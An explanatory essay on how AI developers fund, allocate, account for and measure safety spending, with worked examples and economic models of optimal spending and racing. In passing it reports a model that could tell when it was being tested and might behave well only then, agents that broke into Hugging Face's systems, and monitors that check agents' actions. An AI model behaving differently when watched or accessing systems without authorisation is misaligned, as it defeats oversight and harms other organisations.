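# How Funding and Budget Control Affect Spending on AI Safety

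## What is a safety budget, and how is it set?

A safety budget is the share of a company's resources that goes to keeping its products from doing harm. Airlines and drug makers have had such budgets for decades. For an artificial intelligence (AI) company, safety spending is the money, computing power and staff time it uses, and the delay it accepts, to prevent harm from AI systems. These harms range from a chatbot giving a user dangerous medical advice to a system helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into another company's computers without being asked.

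The largest budgets belong to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks five of them in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026): OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceXAI. None has as many chips or researchers as it would like, so safety work has to share them with the company's other work. Anthropic acknowledged in the draft prospectus for its stock-market listing that its safety research competes with the development of new models for computing power, money and skilled people, as The Indian Express reported in *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

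### What the spending covers

Research is the part of a safety budget that most people think of. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer) and evaluation (measuring what a model can and will do). Anthropic counts all three when it measures the computing power it gives to safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). OpenAI, for example, published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. These experiments matter because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are.

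Testing before release is more practical. Testers try to get a new model to help with weapons or hacking, and they look for signs that it deceives its users. Testing gets harder as models improve, because a model may notice the test and behave well only for that reason. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra, a model OpenAI released in 2026, could tell around half the time that it was in a test.

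Once a model is in use, the developer pays for monitoring and for safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that thousands of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) do research and engineering work at Anthropic, and that a monitor checks every action before it takes effect.

Security is a separate item. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and a thief who copied it could remove its safeguards. The 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy calls for protection against company insiders as well as outside attackers, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

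Some safety spending goes outside the company, as grants to researchers or free computing power. METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people that tests leading AI models, takes computing credits from the major AI companies but no money, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Anthropic has committed $200 million to working with governments on the economic effects of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Whether research on jobs and wages counts as safety spending depends on how broadly one defines "harm".

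The least visible item in a safety budget is forgone revenue, because hardly any of it appears in a list of expenses. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a critic in October 2026, he listed costly choices that included delaying a model called Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and filtering requests about biology very strictly. Mowshowitz, who relays the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

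### Money, compute, staff and time

Money is the most familiar unit of a safety budget, and it pays for salaries, grants and outside auditors. For a frontier developer, compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, is probably scarcer. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its operating expenses, as The Korea Times reported in *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). A chip running a safety experiment can't train a new model or serve customers at the same time.

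A safety experiment uses a set amount of compute and then ends, while a safeguard adds ongoing compute overhead, the extra computing power that a safety measure requires on top of work the company would do anyway. If a monitor has to check every action each agent takes, its cost rises as the business grows and the agents do more.

Anthropic cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort because some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips, Business Today reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Mint reports that Anthropic's automated systems examined more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those go to a person. Doubling the number of chips would do little for those 50 cases if staff had no time to read them.

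A safety budget also includes calendar time, such as the weeks between the end of training and the start of sales, or a pause in training while staff fix a problem. In 2024 many OpenAI employees thought its o1 model was not ready, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, pushed to launch it anyway, according to Fortune (2024). The magazine described the episode as part of wider disputes between teams responsible for limiting risk and teams responsible for sales, so safety may not have been the only objection. Rodriguez argues that in each week a company holds back, a competitor can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers.

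These units can't be freely exchanged for one another, so a company can be generous with one and sparing with another. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of its accounts in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but it still counted compute among the things its safety researchers must compete for. A company with plenty of cash can't quickly buy more chips if the industry books them years ahead.

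OpenAI's Superalignment team had a similar mismatch. The company set it up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. It had prominent leaders and, by the time it closed in May 2024, about 25 staff. But it lacked chips, according to the half-dozen people who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. A company could also give a safety team plenty of researchers and chips but only a week to finish its tests.

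### Where the money comes from

Six funding models matter for what follows, and they differ in who can ask for the money back or redirect it.

A start-up sells stakes privately to investors. The Korea Times names venture capital firms, sovereign wealth funds and large technology companies as the backers of the AI race so far. A unit of a large listed company, such as Google DeepMind, gets its budget from its parent. A listed public benefit corporation sells shares on a stock exchange, but its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. Anthropic applied to list as one in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company with a non-profit parent, such as OpenAI, raises commercial money, but its parent has no shareholders. Philanthropy pays for much of the work outside the companies, including most of METR's.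 Governments pay for public bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.

### The vocabulary of budgets

Accountants separate costs by how easily a manager can stop them. A committed cost is spending that a contract, a law or technical necessity fixes in advance. For example, Anthropic expects to owe SpaceXAI roughly $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity once all of it is available, according to the prospectus quoted by Hindustan Times. A discretionary cost, such as a study of how future models might deceive their testers, is spending that managers can cut in the current period without breaking a contract or stopping current sales. Much safety research seems to be discretionary, but a filter that a law requires is a committed cost.

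A cost centre is a unit that earns no revenue, so managers judge it by what it spends. A team that checks models for knowledge of biological weapons is one example. The budget owner is the person or body that can approve, move or withdraw funding. Two research leaders appear to fill that role for research compute at OpenAI. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said in September 2026 that "Mark or Jakob" make the actual decisions (Exame, *Precisamos levar os riscos a sério*, 2026).

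Companies can also restrict their own spending choices, to varying degrees. An earmark is a sum or share promised to one purpose in advance. In 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the Superalignment effort, over four years. A ring-fenced fund is stricter, since the money is held separately under rules that forbid any other use. An example would be a foundation that may spend its endowment only on safety research.

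A release gate is a rule that controls timing instead of money. It bars a model from further training, use or sale until staff have finished specified safety work, such as testing whether the model can help with a cyberattack. Anthropic's 2026 policy comes close to a gate because it gives senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (trustees with no financial stake in the company) a chance to veto large advances in capability. Mowshowitz points out that the company can rewrite the policy at any time, and he reads it as more a plan than a commitment.

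### One budget cycle

Frontier developers publish little about how they set budgets. The most detailed account is Kahn's, which covers one team at OpenAI and relies on anonymous sources; OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The best guide to annual planning and hiring is ordinary corporate practice, along with a few facts from company filings and interviews.

The cycle begins with an annual plan, in which executives forecast revenue, choose which models to train and set rough release dates. By then, they have already committed to much of their spending on computing. Developers must reserve much of their computing capacity years in advance, before they know how much customers will use, as The Indian Express explained in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Anthropic's computing agreements total $475 billion over a decade, and the company cannot cancel most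 of them, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

Such a contract sets how much the company must pay, but not which team gets the chips. The company has to earn that money, and Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. This is the first point at which safety work can lose out, because if the plan starts from release dates, testing gets whatever time is left.

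The next step is to divide compute, first between customers and research, then among research teams. Even favoured projects face a severe shortage. In April 2026 Brockman told Kantrowitz, in the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI did not have enough compute for its top two product priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that carries out hard tasks. Giving chips to a safety team therefore means taking them from something another executive wants. Brockman now runs both products and computing infrastructure, as CzechCrunch reported in *V OpenAI roste moc jednoho muže, ale Altman to není*, though he says he leaves the split of research compute to others.

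Safety teams can lose compute when a developer shifts it from research to customers, even if no one decides to cut safety work. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, gives 60 to customers and 40 to research, and promises its safety teams a tenth of the research share. The safety teams get 4 units. If the developer then moves 10 units from research to customers to meet demand, research falls to 30 units and the safety teams to 3. They have lost a quarter of their compute, although they still get a tenth of the research share.

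A finance department typically also caps the number of posts in each team, and a team with chips but too few engineers cannot use the chips it has. Cuts to a team's staff can easily go unnoticed, as when a manager leaves a vacancy open or moves a researcher to a product team. When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, it reassigned the remaining members to other work, so it lost a safety group without necessarily losing any of those staff.

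The plan changes during the year. Kahn reports that OpenAI reassesses its compute budget every quarter and that, between reassessments, researchers can ask for "flex" compute, which is extra capacity for new projects. His sources said that executives routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. A safety team can therefore have its allocation cut in a quarterly reassessment and then be refused when it asks for the lost compute back.

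Reallocation can also favour safety. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brockman said afterwards that the company had slowed several runs and put its processes through a very painful readjustment, according to Exame. Managers who can quickly take chips from a safety team can also respond quickly to a safety problem, though in this case OpenAI made the changes only after an incident.

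The last decision in the cycle is whether to release the model on the planned date. Earlier delays have added up by then, and shortening testing is the obvious way to make up the time. A release gate can delay the release until the model meets safety requirements, unless the company relaxes them. In 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Within one year, OpenAI paused its biggest training run, for Astra, for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests, and later, by Rodriguez's account, released the model after the testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe.

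## How much do AI developers spend on safety, and can outsiders tell?

Outsiders can now estimate a frontier developer's total spending fairly well, but not how much of it goes to safety. Companies sometimes announce a figure for part of their safety work, such as a promised share of compute, but outsiders can't check it against the company's accounts because the accounts don't list safety costs separately.

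### What the accounts show

The best information comes from companies that have listed on a stock exchange or applied to do so, since they must publish detailed accounts. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Epoch AI used their documents to divide their costs into four parts: research and development (R&D) compute, which goes into training models and running experiments; other compute, which mostly runs finished models for customers; staff; and everything else. Anthropic had not yet published accounts, so Epoch estimated its costs from reports in The Information, a technology news outlet, and calls those estimates "somewhat speculative".

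| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Other compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | (in the line above) | 27% | 15% |

None of these budget lines is specifically for safety. The pay of a researcher who studies deception in models would fall under staff and the chips she uses under R&D compute, alongside spending on the people and chips that make the models more capable.

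Epoch's estimate, based on press reports, implied that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025. That was about 7% below the $7.33 billion Anthropic later disclosed in its prospectus. Nobody can check an estimate of safety spending this way, because the accounts don't give a figure for it.

Only part of R&D compute spending goes into final training runs, the ones that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that share by converting the number of calculations each released model needed into hours of chip time, then multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Final runs came to 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Epoch's earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest went on smaller experiments, artificial training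 data, unreleased models and other research.

That remainder includes compute for safety research. Denain and Wu's method can't estimate it separately, because the method works backwards from released models and most safety experiments don't produce one. They hoped that further stock-market listings would bring better data.

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus gives better totals. In the first half of the year, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that free access to Claude took at most another $640 million, leaving at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

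The same article lists the company's three main costs as the cost of revenue (running Claude for paying customers), R&D, and sales and marketing. Safety is not listed separately and probably falls under at least two of these. Filters that check customers' requests would be part of the cost of revenue. Alignment experiments and the monitors that check Anthropic's own agents would be R&D, which includes internal use. A reader can't separate these safety costs from the rest. Safety's share of research is even harder to determine, because Anthropic uses one pool of compute for everything and, as Tom's Hardware notes, does not disclose how it divides that pool.

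A week later Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which brought the accounts up to the end of September. Compute and infrastructure made up $18.8 billion of the $34.5 billion in operating expenses over nine months, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. One addition concerns safety, but it is a warning to investors, not an expense. Anthropic now thinks it may "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

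Some safety measures may not change a developer's accounts. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express's report on the company's prospectus. Tom's Hardware interprets Anthropic's largest contracts with Google and Amazon as requiring a minimum payment whether or not the company uses the chips. A delay could therefore set Anthropic back by months while barely changing its compute bill.

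### What outsiders measure instead

Because the accounts have no separate line for safety, outsiders look for other measures of effort. One way is to use job titles, team pages and company announcements to count the people who work on safety, then divide by total staff. The total is now fairly reliable for Anthropic, which had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The count of safety staff is much less reliable. An engineer who builds a filter for biology questions may have the same job title as one who builds a shopping feature, and a researcher who gets models to follow instructions more reliably is improving both safety and the product.

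Job adverts are another possible source, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of those from Anthropic and OpenAI. Adverts show whom a company wants to hire, but not how many safety researchers have left or moved to a product team.

Even an accurate head count doesn't show what resources safety staff have. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, was short of chips, not people. Head counts will probably become less informative as AI systems do more of the work. Financial Express reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. If AI agents also take over safety experiments, a developer could expand its safety work by using more compute, without adding safety staff.

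Published research is easier to count than staff. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used an AI model to estimate from each title how likely the piece was to be about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a trend for each company. Safety's share rose at OpenAI, seemed to rise slightly at DeepMind, and clearly fell at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation for safety comes mostly from its work around 2023.

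These numbers are weak evidence. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post would shift a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlap or nearly do. Finke also counts every post or paper equally, however much work it took, and acknowledges that Anthropic's product side may have become more vocal while the share of safety work stayed the same.

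Readers of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found further problems with its count. One pointed out that the count had left out much of Anthropic's safety work, which appears only on a separate alignment site. Finke accepted this and expected to make a second version. Another reader noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its Gemini language models, which lowers its safety share.

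The most damaging objection in that discussion was that frontier developers rarely publish research that helps make their language models more capable, though many still publish safety work. Finke had assumed that developers would publish successful results after six months or so.

Suppose a company runs 100 research projects, 10 of them on safety, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the others. Safety is 10% of its research but 40% of its publications. If it then becomes more secretive and publishes only 4 of the others, safety's share of publications rises to 67%, although nobody has moved to safety work. Publications can also understate safety's share of research. Safety researchers at DeepMind whom Finke knows seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. Publication shares are therefore a poor way to compare companies, and they can mislead about a single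 company too unless its secrecy stays constant.

Finke recommends a different source, the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Outside experts grade developers on their safety practices, so the Index covers much more than publications. But it is better suited to judging how a company behaves than to working out what it spends. A company could improve its grade cheaply by publishing a clear safety policy, while an expensive monitoring system that it keeps confidential might not raise its grade at all.

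A company reporting its own safety spending can see its internal records, but it also chooses what to count and when to publish. Anthropic's measure of safety compute, for instance, counts research and evaluation, so it may not include the compute used to filter customers' requests. OpenAI's 20% pledge is easy to misread as a fifth of all the compute the company would ever buy.

What a company says about its safety spending can also depend on its audience. A company trying to hire researchers who worry about AI has a reason to emphasize that spending, while a company courting investors may have a reason to play it down. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic does this in its prospectus, understating its willingness to make sacrifices for safety so that it sounds as much as possible like a normal business. If he is right, a company could give recruits and investors quite different impressions of the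 same budget.

### How the share changes with the denominator

Even if a developer published its safety spending in full, whether it seemed like a lot or a little would depend on what readers compared it with. The example here uses Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 because the totals are public, but the safety figures are invented.

Suppose alignment and interpretability research used $150 million of compute in those six months and occupied 160 people. Adding evaluation and testing before release brings the total to $450 million and 400 people, and adding monitors, filters and security brings it to $800 million and 800 people.

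| What counts as safety | Share of all compute ($8.95 billion) | Share of compute for training, research and internal use ($5.93 billion) | Share of staff (5,300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | 1.7% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The above plus evaluation and testing | 5.0% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| All of the above plus monitors, filters and security | 8.9% | not comparable | 15.1% |

The same company could truthfully report that safety takes either 1.7% or 15% of its resources. It could also report a figure lower than the 5.0% in the second row by dividing the same $450 million by its total operating expenses of about $17.0 billion, which gives 2.7% before salaries.

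One cell has no figure because some of the filters run on customers' requests, and the $5.93 billion excludes that compute. Dividing $800 million by $5.93 billion would therefore give a meaningless 13.5%. The other shares in that column are upper limits because Tom's Hardware gives $5.93 billion as a minimum.

Estimates that developers spend "1 to 8 per cent" on safety circulate on machine-written wikis, but they cite no source and are not worth relying on. Readers can't tell which spending counts as safety or what total the percentage is a share of. Depending on those definitions, the invented company above could fall inside or outside the range without changing anything it does. A law that set a minimum share for safety would first have to define both the spending that counts and the total.

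Spending that only arguably counts as safety can exceed the core safety budget. Anthropic has committed $200 million to work on AI's economic effects, according to Hindustan Times. That is more than the compute bill behind the first row of the table. Rijo reports that the company's programme for matching charitable donations produced $2.0 billion of charges in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If some of that money reaches charities that fund AI safety research, a broad definition of safety spending might include that share, though it would not fund Anthropic's own safety teams.

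The share spent on safety also depends on total spending, which changes quickly in this industry. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year. A safety programme that used a constant $225 million of compute a quarter would have dropped from 5.0% of the total to 2.3%.

Higher compute prices would account for some of that drop. The third quarter included $5.0 billion of compute that Anthropic rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than the same capacity under a long contract. When the company pays more for the extra chips that serve its customers, safety's share of spending falls even if safety still gets the same share of the chips.

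Safety spending can also rise while its share of compute spending falls. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, so a tenth of that would have been $43 million. Half a per cent of its compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 would be about $49 million. Critics could cite a 95% fall in safety's share, and the company could reply that its safety teams now got more in a quarter than they used to get in a year.

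Whether safety spending is measured by staff or by compute matters more each year because the two grow at different speeds. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses in the nine months to September 2026 were 329% higher than a year earlier, while its headcount grew by about 170% over the year. A safety team that hired as fast as the rest of the company would have kept its share of staff, but it would have needed more than four times as much money for compute to keep its share of compute spending.

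Compute can be measured by calculations performed or by money spent. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If safety research consists mostly of experiments, it accounts for a smaller share of a developer's calculations than of its compute spending.

The best denominator for safety spending depends on the question. Research compute is probably the most useful for judging whether safety research is keeping up with more powerful models, since safety research and model development both use it. For filters and monitors, it makes more sense to compare the cost with the amount of use they have to cover. Yearly figures for safety staff and hours of chip time are better than shares for showing whether a company has cut its safety work, because they don't depend on how quickly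 the rest of the company grows or on what it pays for chips.

### Companies that use AI

A bank or hospital that buys AI models has its own safety costs, such as checking the models' answers and training staff to notice mistakes. Figures for this spending come mainly from surveys in which executives report how much their companies spend on AI ethics or governance. IBM's Institute for Business Value runs a series of these surveys.

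IBM also sells software for AI governance, and other companies that sell such tools or advice run surveys on the subject too. A finding that companies are spending more on governance, or that the biggest spenders earn better returns, is useful advertising for these sellers. That doesn't make the executives' answers false, but it does mean that a percentage from such a survey is of little use without the number and type of companies asked and the exact wording of the question.

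The wording matters because "AI ethics" is even vaguer than "AI safety". One executive might include the lawyers who handle customers' personal data, while another might count only the people who test models for bias. Many will answer from memory, since few companies are likely to track AI ethics spending separately.

The share of AI spending that goes to governance can also fall when governance hasn't been cut. Suppose a retailer spends $20 million a year on AI, including $1 million on governance, a share of 5%. If it buys another $20 million of AI services the next year and keeps governance spending the same, the share falls to 2.5%, even though the same people are doing the same checks. Even a reliable figure for the retailer would be a poor guide to a frontier developer's spending, because the retailer pays to use a finished model carefully, while the developer also has to pay for the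 research and testing that go into making the model safe.

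## Is safety spending an investment or a cost that can be cut?

Safety spending is both. It resembles an investment because a company pays for safety work now and benefits later, if at all. But accounting rules treat most of it as a cost of the current year, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. A manager who needs savings can therefore often cut it without immediate harm to the business.

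### Two views of the same money

One argument for calling safety spending an investment is that it helps companies sell their models. A hospital won't buy a model that gives dangerous medical advice, and a bank won't give an AI agent access to its systems if the agent might misuse that access. Safety work also prevents losses. For example, OpenAI lost research time because of the Hugging Face break-in, which also harmed another company.

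Safety research can also outlast the model it was meant for, since a method for detecting deception in one model may work on the next. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats this research as a stock of knowledge that lowers the risk from every later system, so earlier research reduces more of the total risk. Gan starts with a developer that gives 50% of its compute to making models more capable, 45% to serving customers and 5% to safety. In the economic model, moving compute from customers to safety, especially early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would otherwise have received during the period. Gan chose the starting risks for illustration, so the percentages are not forecasts.

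Someone looking for savings sees safety work as a cost, because a company can't record a prevented accident as income. A product team can report its sales, but a safety team can't show how much the flaws it found would have cost the company. Discretionary safety research is therefore easier to cut than a legally required filter, even though research on the dangers of future models may have the most lasting value.

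Computer security has the same problem. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) notes that security spending shares many features with capital expenditure on things like buildings and machines, but that firms usually treat too large a share of it as an everyday operating cost.

### How accountants treat safety work

Accountants can expense a cost, which means subtracting all of it from profit straight away, or capitalise it, which means recording it as an asset and subtracting part of it each year over the asset's useful life. The US accounting standard ASC 730 requires companies to expense almost all research and development costs as they arise.

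Suppose a company would earn $500 million a year without a one-off $100 million safety project. If it expenses the project, it reports a profit of $400 million in the first year and $500 million in each of the next four. If it capitalises the project and spreads the cost over five years, it reports $480 million every year. Either way, it pays the same cash and reports the same total profit over the five years.

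Whether safety work is expensed or capitalised affects how much a cut seems to help. Cancelling the expensed project adds $100 million to this year's profit, while cancelling the capitalised one adds only $20 million. A manager who is about to miss an earnings target therefore has more reason to cut safety work if it is expensed.

US rules allow an exception for internal-use software (ASC 350-40). The category generally includes software that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy, so it could cover a chatbot. In September 2025, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules, replaced the test for when companies must start capitalising the costs of such software. The old test requires them to start once they have finished the preliminary project stage (Deloitte, 2025). Under the new test, they must start once management has committed to funding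 the project and the company will probably complete it and use the software as intended, provided there is no significant uncertainty about development (RSM, 2025). The change takes effect for financial years beginning after December 15, 2027, though companies may adopt it sooner, according to Grant Thornton.

The condition about uncertainty matters most for AI. RSM's *FASB modernizes the accounting for internal-use software costs* (2025) describes two signs of uncertainty: the software has novel or unproven features and coding and testing haven't yet resolved the doubts about them, or the company hasn't settled what the software must be able to do. Both probably apply to a frontier model for much of its development, since developers find out what a model can do by training and testing it. Safety testing helps to resolve that uncertainty, so a company may have done much of the testing before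 it can start capitalising costs. *FASB Revises Internal-Use Software Cost Guidance* (Prince and Orrell, 2025) reports that the board expects companies to capitalise less of the cost of software they deliver through the cloud.

After a model is released, the daily work of monitoring it and reviewing suspicious conversations looks more like maintenance than like building something new. Companies must still expense maintenance and staff training under the amended rules, according to KPMG's *Accounting for internal-use software costs* (2025).

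Many other countries use an international standard, IAS 38, which also makes companies expense research. Companies must capitalise development costs, but only if they can show that the project is technically feasible, that they intend to finish it and have the resources to do so, that they can use or sell the result, that it will probably bring future economic benefits, and that they can measure its cost reliably. They must also control those benefits, which would be hard to claim for a safety method they had published for everyone to use. Once a company has expensed a cost, it can't later record it as an asset, even if the research proves valuable.

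Some safety work could still qualify as an asset under either set of rules, though alignment and interpretability research almost never would. For example, if engineers write a filter for a product whose design the company has already settled and tested, the company may count their pay as part of the cost of an asset.

Under these rules, companies also expense most research that makes models more capable, but that research can lead to a new product and sales that justify the spending.

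### How much should a company spend?

The best level of safety spending depends on whose losses count. Suppose, for example, that the probability of a harmful accident is 0.10 × e^(−S/50), where S is safety spending in millions of dollars. With no spending, the probability is 10%. The first $50 million lowers it to 3.7% and the next $50 million to 1.4%, so each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before.

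If the accident would cost the company $2 billion, its expected loss without safety spending is 10% of that, or $200 million. The company wants to minimise the sum of its spending and its remaining expected loss:

S + 200 × e^(−S/50)

It should keep spending as long as another $1 million lowers the expected loss by more than $1 million. The reduction from each extra $1 million is (200/50) × e^(−S/50), or 4 × e^(−S/50). Setting this equal to 1 gives e^(S/50) = 4, so S = 50 × ln 4, or about $69 million.

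For any loss L, in millions of dollars, the same steps give S = 50 × ln(L/500). The table applies this formula to the company, to society as a whole, and to a manager who counts only half of the company's loss. The last column is the spending plus society's expected loss, which includes the company's.

| Loss that counts | Best spending | Remaining probability | Total expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
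| Half the company's loss, $1 billion | 50 × ln 2 = $35 million | 5% | $1,035 million |
| The company's whole loss, $2 billion | 50 × ln 4 = $69 million | 2.5% | $569 million |
| Society's loss, $20 billion | 50 × ln 40 = $184 million | 0.25% | $234 million |

The company in the second row spends the amount that is best for itself, but this is $115 million less than would be best for society. The extra money would prevent $450 million of expected harm, nearly all of it to other people. A company may avoid paying for such harm because victims can't prove who caused it, or because the damage exceeds everything the company owns. If it expected to bear $500 million or less, its optimal spending under the formula would be zero.

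A manager who expects to leave before an accident happens might count only half of the company's loss and cut safety spending from $69 million to $35 million. This would raise the probability of an accident from 2.5% to 5%. Her decision would be hard to detect from accident records because it would cause only one extra accident in every 40 such cases. Even a manager who spent nothing would avoid an accident nine times out of ten.

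Treating safety work as an investment also changes how much a company should spend on it. If the same work protected two successive models, each with a possible $2 billion loss, the company would do best to spend 50 × ln 8, or $104 million. A manager who counted only the benefit to the first model would spend $69 million.

The effectiveness of safety spending can matter more than the size of the loss. If the spending were half as effective, so that it took $100 million to achieve what $50 million does above, the company would still spend $69 million but would be left with a 5% risk. If it were a quarter as effective, the company would do best to spend nothing. A low budget can therefore mean that managers care little about an accident or that they doubt the available measures would prevent one.

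Gordon and Loeb studied this kind of choice for companies protecting information from attackers. For two broad families of curves relating spending to risk, they proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without extra security. The curve in the example belongs to one of those families, so the limit for the company is about $74 million of its $200 million expected loss. Its best spending is $69 million, or 35%. For society, the best spending is only 9% of the $2 billion expected loss.

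The limit comes from the way returns diminish. If r is the expected loss divided by $50 million, the best amount to spend, as a share of that loss, is ln(r)/r. This share is highest when r equals e, which here means an expected loss of $136 million and spending of $50 million.

The 37% limit shouldn't cap spending against AI catastrophes. Gordon and Loeb assumed that a company cares only about average losses, and they explicitly left out catastrophic losses. They also assumed that even a little extra money buys a little extra safety. If a $190 million measure would remove the whole risk and nothing cheaper would help, a company facing a $200 million expected loss should buy it, even though it costs 95% of that loss.

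Gordon and Loeb also found that the greatest danger doesn't always warrant the most spending. In one of their examples, with $400,000 at stake, it was best to spend nothing if an attack's chance of succeeding was below about 10% or above about 70%. At the high end, protection cost too much for the improvement it bought. A developer following the same logic might neglect its hardest safety problem because it saw no affordable way to make progress.

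### What competition adds

The company in the example faces no risk that a rival will launch first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model whose result depends entirely on that risk. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Each team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

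Capabilities vary at random between 0 and μ. If μ is large, capability usually decides the race and cutting corners helps little. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, not the mathematical constant used above. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each weighs two effects of slightly cutting its safety level, s. The cut raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But with n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut only makes its own system more dangerous. The two effects balance when s = μ/(e × n). If that formula gives more than 1, the team chooses full safety.

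With μ = 1 and two completely hostile teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger completely, but this is better evidence of the model's sensitivity than of how easily real rivals could make peace.

If the two hostile teams in the race know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. This result concerns information about capability, so it isn't an argument against publishing safety budgets.

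Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one winner and leave out customers, courts and regulators. AI companies release one system after another, and they can lose business over a dangerous release. The race model therefore can't be used to estimate the risk from today's developers. It does show how a team that would itself suffer from a disaster might still choose to be less safe, because waiting could let another team win.

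To add that pressure to the earlier example, suppose every $1 million of safety work also delays release enough to lose $1 million in sales. Each $1 million of safety work then costs the company $2 million, and the best spending falls from $69 million to 50 × ln 2, or about $35 million. The short-sighted manager chose the same amount, but here the company chooses it even though it counts its whole loss. A release gate that applied to every competitor could reduce the sales lost by waiting.

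### How much should society spend?

Economists have also asked how much a whole country should pay to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value that US government agencies put on saving a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head.

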